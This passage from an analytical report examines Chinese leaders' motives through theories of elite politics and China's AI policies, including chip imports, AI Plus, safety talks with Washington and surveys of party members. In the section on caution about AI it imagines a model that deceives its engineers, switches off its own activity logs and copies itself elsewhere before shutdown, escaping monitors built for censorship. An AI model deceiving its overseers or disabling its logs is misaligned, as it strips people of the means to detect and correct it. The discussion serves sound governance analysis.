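*Coalitions of the Weak* (Shih, 2022) examines how leaders of one-party states come to dominate their colleagues. Shih summarised the logic in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Victor C. Shih* (2022). Everyone in such a state professes loyalty, so the leader cannot tell who is plotting against him or how many officials would follow a rival. He would find out only in an open struggle, when it would be too late. He can promote people who have been loyal before, but a loyal lieutenant with enough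 allies may still turn on him. It is safer to appoint people too weak to overthrow him, either junior officials with few allies or senior ones whose past mistakes he can use against them.

Mao did this after 1971, when his chosen successor, Lin Biao, died while fleeing the country. He filled the Politburo with young radicals, a few veterans who had little formal power, and men from the Fourth Front Army, whose former commander had defied Mao in the 1930s. Nobody could challenge him, even as his health and mind failed. In the 1980s Deng and other veterans promoted inexperienced technocrats, including Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who never threatened them. Shih thinks the same weakness later left the technocrats unable to resist Xi.

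The strategy makes the leader safer but government worse. Weak officials carry out his wishes whatever the consequences and have little ability or incentive to build institutions that might outlast him.

Xi did not clearly fit the theory in 2022. Shih told China Leadership Monitor that Xi was mostly promoting people he trusted, and that only Wang Huning, who had spent most of his career as an adviser and had few allies, was plainly weak. Shih added that fighting among Xi's followers might push Xi towards Mao's approach. The purges since then are consistent with this, but whether they support the theory depends on who replaces the people purged. In the interview with Patel, Shih suggested that some officials may now rise because they are not very good and so depend on Xi. He gave the example of Vice Premier He Lifeng, whom he blames for an enormous property bubble in the city of Tianjin. But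 He Lifeng worked with Xi in Fujian in the 1980s, so personal trust explains his promotion equally well. The 2027 party congress will be a better test. If Shih is right, the newcomers to the leadership should have small networks or blemished records.

The historian Joseph Torigian has also found that policy matters little in struggles for the top job. Shih (2023) reviewed his book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, which compares the struggles after Stalin's and Mao's deaths. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, suddenly favoured liberal reforms, but his colleagues had him executed because none of them could trust him. Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and her allies were open to some changes in economic policy, but their rivals sent troops to arrest them anyway. Torigian concludes that prestige and control of armed men decided both contests. Shih agrees with much of this but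 thinks Torigian underrates institutions. Generals with hundreds of thousands of troops never tried to take the top post, because they accepted that the party commands the army. On either account, a Chinese leader has reason to care a great deal about who controls the AI that soldiers and police use.

### Devotion to the party as a belief

In Shih's account, leaders want power for its own sake. Torigian's later work suggests that some sincerely believe the party must rule. If so, their ideology and their wish for power are inseparable. Torigian's 2025 biography of Xi's father, Xi Zhongxun, takes its title from an inscription Mao wrote for the elder Xi in 1943, "The party's interests come first". A review in The Irish Times (2025) finds the same devotion to the party in father and son.

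Xi Zhongxun joined the party as a teenager in prison. He knew little of Marx's economics but believed that only such a powerful organisation could rescue China from chaos, Torigian told the podcaster Jordan Schneider in *Xi's Father*. In 1962 the party purged him over a novel he had supposedly used to rewrite its history. He spent 16 years in disgrace, Red Guards beat him, and one of his daughters died as a result of the persecution. After returning to office, he still defended party decisions he disagreed with, and he went along with the use of force against protesters in 1989.

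In *The Party's Interests Come First*, Torigian explains this partly through the party's culture, which treated suffering as "forging", a way to strengthen a person's will. Xi Zhongxun, Xi Jinping's father, boasted to a Western historian that the party had persecuted him five times and Deng only three. Party members also spoke of "partyness", meaning discipline, unity and protection of the leader, which could conflict with their "humanity", such as friendship, family and mercy. Xi Zhongxun's loyalty was also calculated, since he had concluded that opposing the party would only make things worse.

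Such devotion is dogmatic by the definition used here, because neither the famine nor his own persecution changed it for long. The elder Xi could still be flexible about policy. He helped set up the first special economic zones, although he at first strongly opposed letting farm families work their own plots.

Xi Jinping may not have inherited his father's outlook. Torigian notes that Xi's siblings drew very different lessons from their father's life, and says Xi often reacts to circumstances instead of following a fixed worldview. But Torigian also told the Hoover Institution (2025) that, for Xi, the party is about putting the organisation's interests ahead of one's own. After the October 2026 plenum, he told NPR that Xi was trying to pass this conviction on to the next generation.

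Shih thinks Xi learned a less noble lesson from the Cultural Revolution, which was never to be on the losing side. As an official in Fujian, Xi built a dormitory for military officers and joined an anti-aircraft regiment, which few local officials would have bothered to do. Some of the officers he met there were generals by the time he took power, and he promoted them. But a devoted party member might also have courted the army, so this episode doesn't settle whether keeping power comes first for Xi.

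The two accounts differ more clearly when Xi's interests conflict with the party's. Abolishing the presidential term limit and naming no successor protect Xi but expose the party to a dangerous succession struggle. That favours Shih's account, unless Xi believes the party cannot yet do without him, which a leader devoted to the party could easily come to believe if nobody contradicted him.

### From fear of rivals to caution about AI

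Shih also told Patel about a speech at Davos in which Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the science and technology commission, said roughly that China should invest in AI but not go all out until it knew what the brakes were. Shih thinks the leaders are afraid that someone outside China, or even inside the party, will use AI to take power from the party, so they want to be able to stop everything if necessary.

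Shih expects party leaders to designate people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI to "put their foot on the brake". He doubts that they will create a new top-level body for this. He was "all but certain" that one or more people at DeepSeek's headquarters could already shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. When Patel asked what would prompt a shutdown, Shih gave the example of an AI producing material about the banned Falun Gong movement faster than censors could control it.

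Shih said that Xi wants to beat the United States and that the government would spend heavily and help DeepSeek obtain chips, so he was not predicting that China would develop AI slowly. Patel noted that China first reacted to DeepSeek's success by encouraging companies to adopt DeepSeek's models, which they did as fast as they could.

Shih's account still suggests a hopeful argument that the party's obsession with power would make everyone safer from AI that escapes human control. On this argument, leaders who fear rivals should also fear any system they cannot control. They should therefore watch its developers closely and shut it down early, even if they lose a great deal by doing so.

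The party's hostility to independent organisations makes it plausible that its leaders put keeping power first, but this doesn't always make a leader cautious. Mao turned the Red Guards on officials he distrusted, and they became so violent that he eventually used the army to restore order. A leader who fears his rivals may start something he can't control if he expects it to hurt them more than him. Xi might take a similar risk with AI if he thought that caution would let the United States win.

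The leaders also might not recognise a disobedient AI as a rival. Shih describes a fear of people who misuse AI, and his example concerns banned content. A censor would find nothing wrong with a model that had learned to deceive its engineers but gave loyal answers about Taiwan. Chinese regulators do list loss of human control among the risks of AI, and a switch installed to stop subversive videos could also stop a model that was resisting its operators. But someone would have to know when to use the switch, and do so before the model had copied itself elsewhere.

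Close supervision may not provide that knowledge. Shih inferred that DeepSeek has such a team from what other companies do. People hired to catch forbidden content may not be able to tell whether a model is deceiving its engineers, and staff who do notice a problem may have reasons to keep quiet. Imagine that an engineer in Hangzhou finds that a model has been switching off its own activity logs. To report it, her manager would have to tell officials that he had let this happen, a few weeks before a launch they had already praised. He might prefer to patch the fault and say nothing. If she went to the press, she could expect punishment.

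Something similar happened at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Twenty days later the government sealed off the city of 11 million people. The state acted forcefully once its leaders accepted the danger, but officials had lost time by suppressing the warning. An AI system that could copy itself might spread in much less than twenty days.

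This problem is worse under Shih's own theory, because aides too weak to threaten a leader are probably also too weak to tell him that his favourite AI programme is dangerous. In 2022 Shih expected the new Standing Committee to accuse critics of Xi's policies of "deviation", which would make bad policies very hard to change.

Even leaders who knew of the danger might hesitate to shut down a system that ran much of the economy or the army, because doing so would be far more disruptive than closing one company's chatbot. They might be especially reluctant if they thought that falling behind the United States also threatened the party's rule, since their fear of losing power would then give them reasons both to stop and to continue. Shih does not regard Xi as reckless. He notes that Xi sincerely wants to take Taiwan but had not made a very risky attempt in 12 years in office. Patel replied that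 Xi might be waiting until China is ready.

The argument is therefore a good reason to expect the party to shut down an AI that openly defied it, but a much weaker reason to expect the party to act early against one whose failures were hidden.

### Using AI to watch rivals

Fear of rivals is also a reason to build more AI. In Shih's theory, the leader's basic problem is that he doesn't know who is loyal. An AI system that read officials' messages, tracked their meetings and flagged unusual friendships could reveal a lot about their loyalty. He might then feel safe enough to promote capable people, or he might purge more of them. AI could also reduce his dependence on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders.

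But such a system would give great power to whoever ran it, because that person could hide a friend's disloyalty or invent an enemy's. Ding's career shows how valuable control of information can be. He worked directly under Xi for only a year, in Shanghai, and Shih suspects that he won Xi's trust by reporting on other leaders there. From 2013 he helped manage the papers that reached Xi. A suspicious leader would want proof that his surveillance AI obeyed only him. He might fund research on making AI obey, but he would be much less interested in making it refuse harmful orders.

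### Telling the three views apart

Each view predicts some control over AI, but if power comes first, the rules should be strictest where AI could help someone challenge the party. Shih expects heavy supervision of AI that creates content or helps to govern, but expects factory automation to need no new political supervision. A leadership concerned with results would concentrate on the uses that did the most harm, including those that caused industrial accidents. A Marxist leadership would pay more attention to who owned the machines.

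The view also predicts that the party will keep some controls even after they are proven useless. Patel suggested that developers could train models not to say forbidden things. Shih replied that the party would still want a person checking everything. Pragmatic leaders would remove the checkers once tests showed that they only caused delays, and Marxist doctrine gives no reason to keep them.

Leaders who put power first would probably also act against an AI company that became too important to replace, even if it was profitable, obedient and ideologically correct. They would probably divide authority over AI among several officials, even if this made policy slower and less coherent. Cai Qi and Ding already oversee different parts of AI policy, but this could also be an ordinary division of labour. If Xi gave one official or company sole control of China's most capable systems without a strong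 check, that would be evidence against the view.

Shih's and Torigian's accounts imply different choices about who could stop an AI system. A leader devoted to the party might give a party institution the power to stop any system, including one he used himself. A leader who cared mainly about his own position would want to be the only person with that power.

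## What China's decisions on AI show about its leaders' motives

A decision is better evidence of leaders' motives when it requires them to give something up. Since 2020 China's leaders have made at least two decisions about technology that required large sacrifices. They campaigned against the country's most successful companies, and they refused American chips that those companies wanted. Their other important decisions on AI have required much smaller sacrifices, and the three views explain most of them equally well.

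### Punishing and forgiving the technology companies

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, complained at a conference in Shanghai that regulators were holding back innovation in finance. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. Regulators halted it two days before trading was due to begin. Over the next two years officials moved against much of the industry:

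- The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, then about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites.
- The CAC began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, had its app taken out of app stores, and later fined it 8 billion yuan.
- The government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people.
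- The games regulator limited children to about three hours of online play a week.

The campaign cost investors heavily and left graduates with fewer jobs in an industry that had hired many of them. Urban youth unemployment reached almost 20 percent in mid-2022, although lockdowns probably contributed more to this than the campaign did.

Each view explains part of the campaign. The treatment of Ant fits the power view best. Regulators had a good reason to worry about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of loans but left banks with nearly all the risk of default. But they already knew this when they cleared the listing. The new factor was a speech only days later in which Ma, a famous billionaire, publicly criticised them.

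The tutoring ban fits the ideological view, because it destroyed a profitable industry in the name of fairness. But officials also had a practical aim, since they hoped cheaper schooling would encourage people to have more children. The fine on Alibaba does not need an ideological explanation, because European regulators have also punished large platforms for abusing their position.

The leadership began to ease its crackdown on technology companies before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022, with Shanghai locked down and the economy weakening, the Politburo promised to finish its "rectification" of internet platforms and support their healthy development. ChatGPT came out seven months later and gave the leaders a second reason to encourage technology companies. In July 2023 regulators closed the Ant Group case with a fine of about 7 billion yuan. In February 2025 Xi invited Jack Ma and Liang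 Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, to a televised meeting with entrepreneurs.

The easing is hard to explain if doctrine was the main motive. A leader who believed that socialism required him to tame private capital should have continued even though growth was slowing and a foreign company had released a good chatbot. The pragmatic view explains why the leadership eased the campaign, but not why it took about 17 months to start and almost three years to settle the most famous case, while the damage was visible on the stock market every day.

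Some of the new controls also outlasted the campaign. State funds kept stakes of about 1 percent in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and companies still have to register their algorithms. The leadership gave up the pressure that was hurting growth and kept the means of supervising companies. Leaders who put power first would choose this combination, but so would pragmatists who thought the remaining controls did little harm.

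### Turning away American chips

Chinese AI developers want more computing power than they can get. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, President Donald Trump agreed to let the American company Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out of the country.

In early November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia chips, enough for 75,000 servers, were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The year before, Chinese officials had also summoned Nvidia over supposed "back doors" in a weaker chip, discouraged companies from buying it, and told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips.

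The refusal has never been complete. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they stated how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Total approvals might stay below 200,000. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

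This policy is hurting Chinese companies. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but no Chinese chip can yet match it for training models. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. AsiaOne also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Orders that large suggest the companies were not satisfied with domestic chips.

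China may also be losing the chance to buy advanced American chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the third quarter, but it has since stopped shipping them and left them out of its sales forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In mid-November Washington restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That could make it harder for Chinese companies to use chips abroad that they can't import.

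Pragmatists can defend the policy as an investment. If companies could buy all the H200s they wanted, they would buy fewer chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which would earn less and improve more slowly. American supply is also unreliable, since Washington has banned, allowed and restricted chips several times in four years. The exceptions support this explanation. Officials permitted H200s for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted companies to favour domestic chips for running them. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease the training bottleneck temporarily while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

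Xi's doctrine gives less clear guidance on chips than it seems to. Its call for self-reliance is a reason to refuse American chips, but it also aims to overtake capitalist countries, which favors buying every good chip available.

On the power view, the party limited American chips because it feared hidden access, and cybersecurity was among the reported reasons for the limits. A leadership that cared only about this would presumably keep the chips away from the police, the army and government offices, and worry less about a company training a shopping assistant. The rule for state-funded data centres fits that expectation, but the wider limits on private companies fit it less well and look more like industrial policy.

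### AI Plus and the dispute over AGI

The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 set a target of 70 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, rising to 90 percent by 2030. The NDRC now puts the overall penetration of AI in key industries at more than 80 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret because a steelworks that controls its furnaces with AI and one that pays for a single chatbot account might both count. The NDRC is also reporting on a programme that it leads.

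The way China is spreading AI is better evidence of its leaders' motives than the figure is. China has set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies can test uses of AI before others copy them. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic institute, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first, because their problems are clear and the benefits are measurable. He wanted schools, hospitals and government offices to go more slowly and avoid putting concepts ahead of results, which is similar to advice Deng gave in 1978.

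Many observers concluded from AI Plus that China's leaders would rather apply AI than race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and researcher Selina Xu argued this in The New York Times in August 2025. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Johnson (2025) replied that the leadership wants both. He argues that wide use of AI brings in money and public support, while frontier research gives China control of the most powerful systems.

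Johnson finds the aim in a long series of documents and institutions. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed "general" AI models and theory among its research topics, and in 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted parts of the field. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city offered computing power, data and research money, partly to explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired designs. Anhui adopted a three-year plan for general AI. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025, the same month Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI.

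Much of this evidence depends on the meaning of the Chinese word *tongyong*, "general" or "general-purpose". *Tongyong* AI can mean a machine as capable as a person or a chatbot that can handle many subjects. Johnson cites an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 where officials were told to plan for both "general large models" and models for particular industries. The contrast suggests that the ministry had the second meaning in mind. A Politburo statement of April 2023 that called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI is also ambiguous. It could be an endorsement of AGI by China's top leaders, or the Politburo may have meant systems like ChatGPT, which was then five months old.

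Other evidence comes from people who don't set national strategy. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but his company sells the computing power needed to pursue it. Provincial governments that hold contests for general AI may mainly want to attract companies and subsidies. The Beijing institute is better evidence, because it was founded two years before ChatGPT and explicitly studies human-like general intelligence. Still, governments fund many research institutes whose subjects aren't central to national strategy.

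The chips waiting in Hong Kong are evidence that China's leaders don't expect AGI soon. If they thought the next two or three years would decide who controlled it, they would probably have let in all 600,000 and supported Huawei in some other way. They seem to want China to have the most advanced AI eventually, but to believe, perhaps wrongly, that it has time to build its own chips first.

Johnson presents his study as a challenge to the idea that China's AI policy is "pragmatic", but he uses the word to mean focused on applications. As this report uses the word, a leader could pursue AGI pragmatically, by funding several approaches and dropping the ones that failed, or spread AI through factories dogmatically, by insisting on it whether or not it helped them.

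AI Plus is weak evidence for choosing between the three views because it fits all of them. Pragmatists would favor its pilot bases. The Marxist view fits the language the State Council used to introduce the plan, which promised a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and deep changes in the relations of production. Leaders who put power first would welcome the economic growth and the proposal to use AI agents in public administration.

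### Extreme risks and the talks with Washington

For years the CAC tested AI models mainly for forbidden content. More recently it and its subordinate bodies have also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, according to Sheehan. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two of those bodies published in September 2025, gives considerable space to extreme risks such as loss of human control.

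Although the framework is not law, officials are using it to plan new technical standards, many of which a new working group on AI safety is drafting. Standards like these put little burden on developers until a regulator refuses to approve a model that fails them.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi asked how people could get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, according to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). He then said that AI must always stay under human control and called on countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Chinese officials often use that phrase to criticise American export controls, though Beijing has its own security concerns about Nvidia's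 chips.

Xi was also competing for influence. The day before the speech, 29 countries had signed an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. According to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. A call for human control helps China present itself as the responsible power, so Xi would have had reason to make it even if he thought the danger was remote.

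The talks with the United States went further than most observers could have expected a year earlier. At a summit in mid-May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. In September, their teams discussed AI during trade negotiations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a safety channel, and the White House said they would call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The term is the Trump administration's, so Xi's acceptance of it doesn't show that he expects superintelligence.

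Before Xi and Trump's third meeting of the year, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods of testing AI models and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged joint work on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They still agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

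Bessent added the next day that both leaders wanted humans to be involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is also vague, since an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who presses a button whenever the machine recommends it are both involved in the decision. Neither country could easily check which of these the other's army was doing.

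Beijing reacted very differently when Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He said a slowdown would require China's cooperation, but he also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed the essay in an editorial.

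Rudd's account of Xi predicts this suspicion, but a government with no ideology would probably have objected too, because Amodei was proposing to hold China back. China's response to a proposal that bound both countries equally would be a better test of Rudd's account.

The ministry also did not refuse to discuss the danger. Castillo and Chan noted that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Less than two weeks after Guo's remarks, Xi agreed to the new dialogue. Beijing seems willing to discuss extreme risk with Washington as an equal, but not to slow down on an American company's terms. Sharing test methods and opening an alert channel would not slow Chinese developers.

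All three views can explain these statements. Leaders as Shih describes them want to be able to stop anything they might not control, pragmatists want to avoid a disaster, and Marxists have no reason to want machines outside human control. We would learn much more if the CAC delayed a Chinese model for deceiving its testers even though the model was ahead of its American rivals.

### Workers replaced by AI

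Chinese law allows an employer to dismiss someone with a month's notice if a major change in objective circumstances has made the contract impossible to carry out. Some employers have argued that the arrival of AI is such a change. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal illegal because the company had chosen to adopt AI and so could not treat the change as an outside event. A court in Hangzhou later sided with an employee whose work was taken over by AI and who lost his job after refusing a lower-paid post.

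The rulings make it more expensive to replace workers with AI, but companies can still do it. An employer can retrain workers, move them to a reasonable alternative job, negotiate their departure or let some contracts expire. A company that breaks the rule normally owes twice the usual severance pay, which for a recent recruit may be only a few months' wages. The law also lists major technological innovation as a ground for mass layoffs, provided the employer has first tried changing the workers' contracts.

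Companies bear most of this cost, and the state bears some indirectly. If a factory must keep paying workers after a machine replaces them, it has less reason to buy the machine, so the rulings work against AI Plus to some extent. Officials may have accepted this because they worry about unemployment, especially among the young.

The rulings are weak evidence of what the top leaders think, because arbitrators and judges made them. But Chinese courts answer to the party, and the authorities publish selected cases to guide other judges, so someone in authority presumably approved of the message. That person's motive could have been a Marxist commitment to defending workers against capital, fear of protests, or concern that people who lose their wages will spend less.

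A Marxist policy would have gone further than the arbitrators did. They treated the map collector's job as a matter of contract, much as a European labour court might have, and let the company's owners keep the profits of automation. The rulings would support the power view if courts became stricter wherever layoffs led to protests and ignored equally bad layoffs elsewhere.

### Which decisions separate the views

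The easing of the campaign against technology companies is the most useful evidence for distinguishing the three views, because it is hard to reconcile with a leadership that puts doctrine first. The decision to stop Ant's listing just after Ma's speech supports the power view. The exceptions for Nvidia chips support the pragmatic view, but less strongly, because they are small and Beijing could withdraw them. AI Plus and the statements on extreme risk fit all three views. The worker rulings do too, though with some reservations about how well they fit Marxism.

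| Decision | Main cost | Pragmatic view | Ideological view | Power-first view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting Ant's listing, 2020 | Investors' confidence | Partly: Ant's lending was risky | Partly: distrust of private capital | Yes: it punished a public critic |
| Banning for-profit tutoring, 2021 | An industry and its jobs | Partly: it might raise the birth rate | Yes | Weakly |
| Easing the campaign, from 2022 | Less pressure on private capital | Yes, but late | No | Yes, since some controls stayed |
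| Keeping most H200 chips out | Scarcer and dearer computing power | Yes, as a long-term investment | Yes, though doctrine could also justify buying | Yes, but mainly for state systems |
| Letting some in for training | Some reliance on American supply | Yes | Weakly | Weakly |
| AI Plus | Public money and computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Framework 2.0, Xi's speech and the US talks | Very little so far | Yes | Yes | Yes |
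| Rulings for replaced workers | Costlier automation | Yes | Partly: ownership is unchanged | Yes |

The pragmatic view fits the decisions in this table well partly because it is hard to disprove. Its defenders can describe any reversal as learning, any delay as patience, and an expensive policy as an investment that has not yet paid off. The chip policy will eventually test that last claim. If Chinese chips were still far behind after several more years, and officials who knew this kept rejecting better foreign ones, self-reliance would look much more like a dogma.

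## Party members and the public compared in surveys

A decision about chips or tutoring companies can fit several motives, so it leaves the leaders' beliefs uncertain. Surveys offer another kind of evidence. They don't cover the Politburo, but several have included enough ordinary party members to compare them with citizens outside the party. If members were more illiberal or rigid than other people, the leaders who rose from their ranks might be too.

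Many scholars would have expected Party members to be illiberal. According to a long-standing view, supporters of authoritarian governments value order and tradition and distrust outsiders. If so, an illiberal party rules a more liberal public, and democracy would put more modern-minded people in charge.

### Members hold more liberal views

Ji and Jiang (2020), in *Enlightened One-Party Rule?*, tested this view with seven nationally representative surveys of China, covering more than 80,000 people over about a decade. On average, party members were substantially more liberal than the public on gender and family, political institutions, and openness to the outside world. They gave more support to equal treatment of men and women, to checks and balances on political power, and to learning from foreign ideas. This was true whether or not they worked in government.

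To combine many questions into one measure, Ji and Jiang used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring tests. It places each person on a hidden scale, here from less to more liberal, and estimates how well each question separates people along it. In a common version for yes-or-no questions, the probability that a person gives the liberal answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

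where θ is the person's position, b is the position at which half of people give the liberal answer, and a measures how sharply the question separates people. Take two people at 0.5 and −0.5 on the scale, and a question with b = 0. If a is 2, they give the liberal answer with probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, so the answer reveals a good deal about who is who. If a is only 0.5, the probabilities are 56 and 44 percent, and the answer reveals very little. The method therefore gives more weight to the sharper question.

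"Liberal" is a relative term in these results. Members can be more liberal than the general public without being liberal by the standards of a country like Sweden, and a member who wants courts to restrain county officials may still want the party to rule.

Ji and Jiang give a historical explanation for this pattern. Some authoritarian parties came to power in poor countries promising to modernise them, so they adopted fairly progressive policies and allied themselves with the more educated and productive parts of society. The Communist Party fits this description in some respects. One of its first major laws, in 1950, banned arranged marriage and gave women the right to divorce, at a time when arranged marriage was considered normal in much of the countryside.

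### Whom the party admits and how it changes them

Party members could be more liberal than the public because the party admits people who already have liberal views (selection) or because membership changes their views (socialization). Ji and Jiang found that selection by education explained about three-quarters of the difference. Socialization also contributed, mostly among older and less educated members.

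This example uses invented numbers to show how researchers can split such a gap. Suppose a survey scores everyone's views from 0 to 100, with higher scores being more liberal.

| Invented example | Share with a degree | Average score with a degree | Average score without | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 20% | 65 | 50 | 53 |
| Members | 60% | 65 | 55 | 61 |

The gap is 8 points. If members scored the same as non-members with the same education, their average would be 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 50 = 59, which is 6 points above the non-members' average. Education therefore explains 6 of the 8 points, or three-quarters. The other 2 points arise because members without a degree score 55, compared with 50 for non-members without one.

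Those 2 points might come from socialization. A farmer who joins the party attends meetings, reads its newspapers and may hear for the first time that daughters should inherit land. But the village branch may have picked a farmer who already believed this. Researchers could separate these explanations by interviewing the same people before and after they joined, but not with a single round of interviews.

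Education helps explain why party members are more liberal than the public in surveys. Recruiters look for capable and obedient people, and many of the capable ones have degrees. Graduates in China tend to hold more liberal views, so the party gains liberal members without necessarily wanting them. The gap between members and the public could shrink as more people outside the party go to university.

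The party also attracts some kinds of graduates more than others. People who want senior posts in government or state companies more or less have to join, but Dickson found that youth and a college education mattered for top jobs in the private sector, while party membership did not. A graduate who wants to found a software company therefore has less reason to join than one who wants to run a city. Xie and Zhang's finding that applicants were more obedient than other students is compatible with Ji and Jiang's, because a student can believe in equality between the sexes and still obey her superiors.

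### How Chinese opinions fit together

*China's Ideological Spectrum*, by Pan and Xu, is the largest study of political opinion in China, and it supports the link between education and liberal views. Its data come from a website that students and researchers at Peking University set up in 2007. Between 2012 and 2014, 460,532 people used the site to say how far they agreed with 50 statements, including that Western multiparty systems are unsuitable for China in its current state and that modern Chinese society needs Confucianism. Official oversight keeps many such questions out of China's national surveys.

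People who favoured democratic institutions also tended to favour free markets and sexual freedom, and were less nationalistic. Those who preferred authoritarian rule tended to want more state control of the economy, more traditional values and a tougher stance towards the West. These groupings may surprise people used to Western politics. Richer and better-educated people tended to hold the more liberal views, as did people in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Pan and Xu found similar links with education and income in a nationally representative survey.

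But the clusters were loose. Pan and Xu tested how well they could predict whether a person would agree with each statement. When they guessed from the average response to each statement, they were right 61 percent of the time. Knowing a person's position on the most informative scale raised this to 69 percent, and adding two more scales raised it to 73 percent. In two American studies, one scale correctly predicted 79 percent of answers. Wu, who repeated the analysis, reports that the three scales together accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation in answers.

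The website's visitors were mostly young men, and 21 percent of all respondents came from Beijing, so Pan and Xu drew a sample of 10,000 that matched China's urban population by province, age and sex. They could not correct for everything that leads someone to answer fifty political questions for no reward. Such people probably think about politics more than most, so the opinions of the general public may be even more loosely connected. The site recorded only sex, year of birth, education and income, so Pan and Xu could not compare party members with anyone else.

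People can hold unrelated opinions as firmly as consistent ones, so these loose clusters don't show that Chinese people are pragmatic. One likely reason the clusters are loose is that China has no legal opposition party to tell people that a view on land ownership goes with a view on free speech, whereas American parties offer voters ready-made sets of opinions.

The opinions were also fairly stable. According to SCCEI's *Is there a Political “Left” or “Right” in China?*, a summary of Pan and Xu's work, they put the same questions to the same people a month apart and a year apart and got closely related answers. Stability is closer to dogmatism than consistency is, because it concerns whether people change their minds. Still, someone who gives the same answer a year later may not have encountered a reason to change it.

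Later surveys found that the urban public disagreed with the government on some important points. In 2018 and 2019, almost 60 percent of respondents supported letting people express positive or negative views on government policy, according to *Public Opinion in China*, an article published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, about Pan and Xu's research. Most also thought the state should not interfere in how many children people have, but only about a third thought individuals should be free to own and sell land. When the researchers asked people to choose between two packages of policies, most preferred free speech even if it led to social instability, whereas the party usually justifies censorship by saying that the public values stability more.

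### The officials in Anhui

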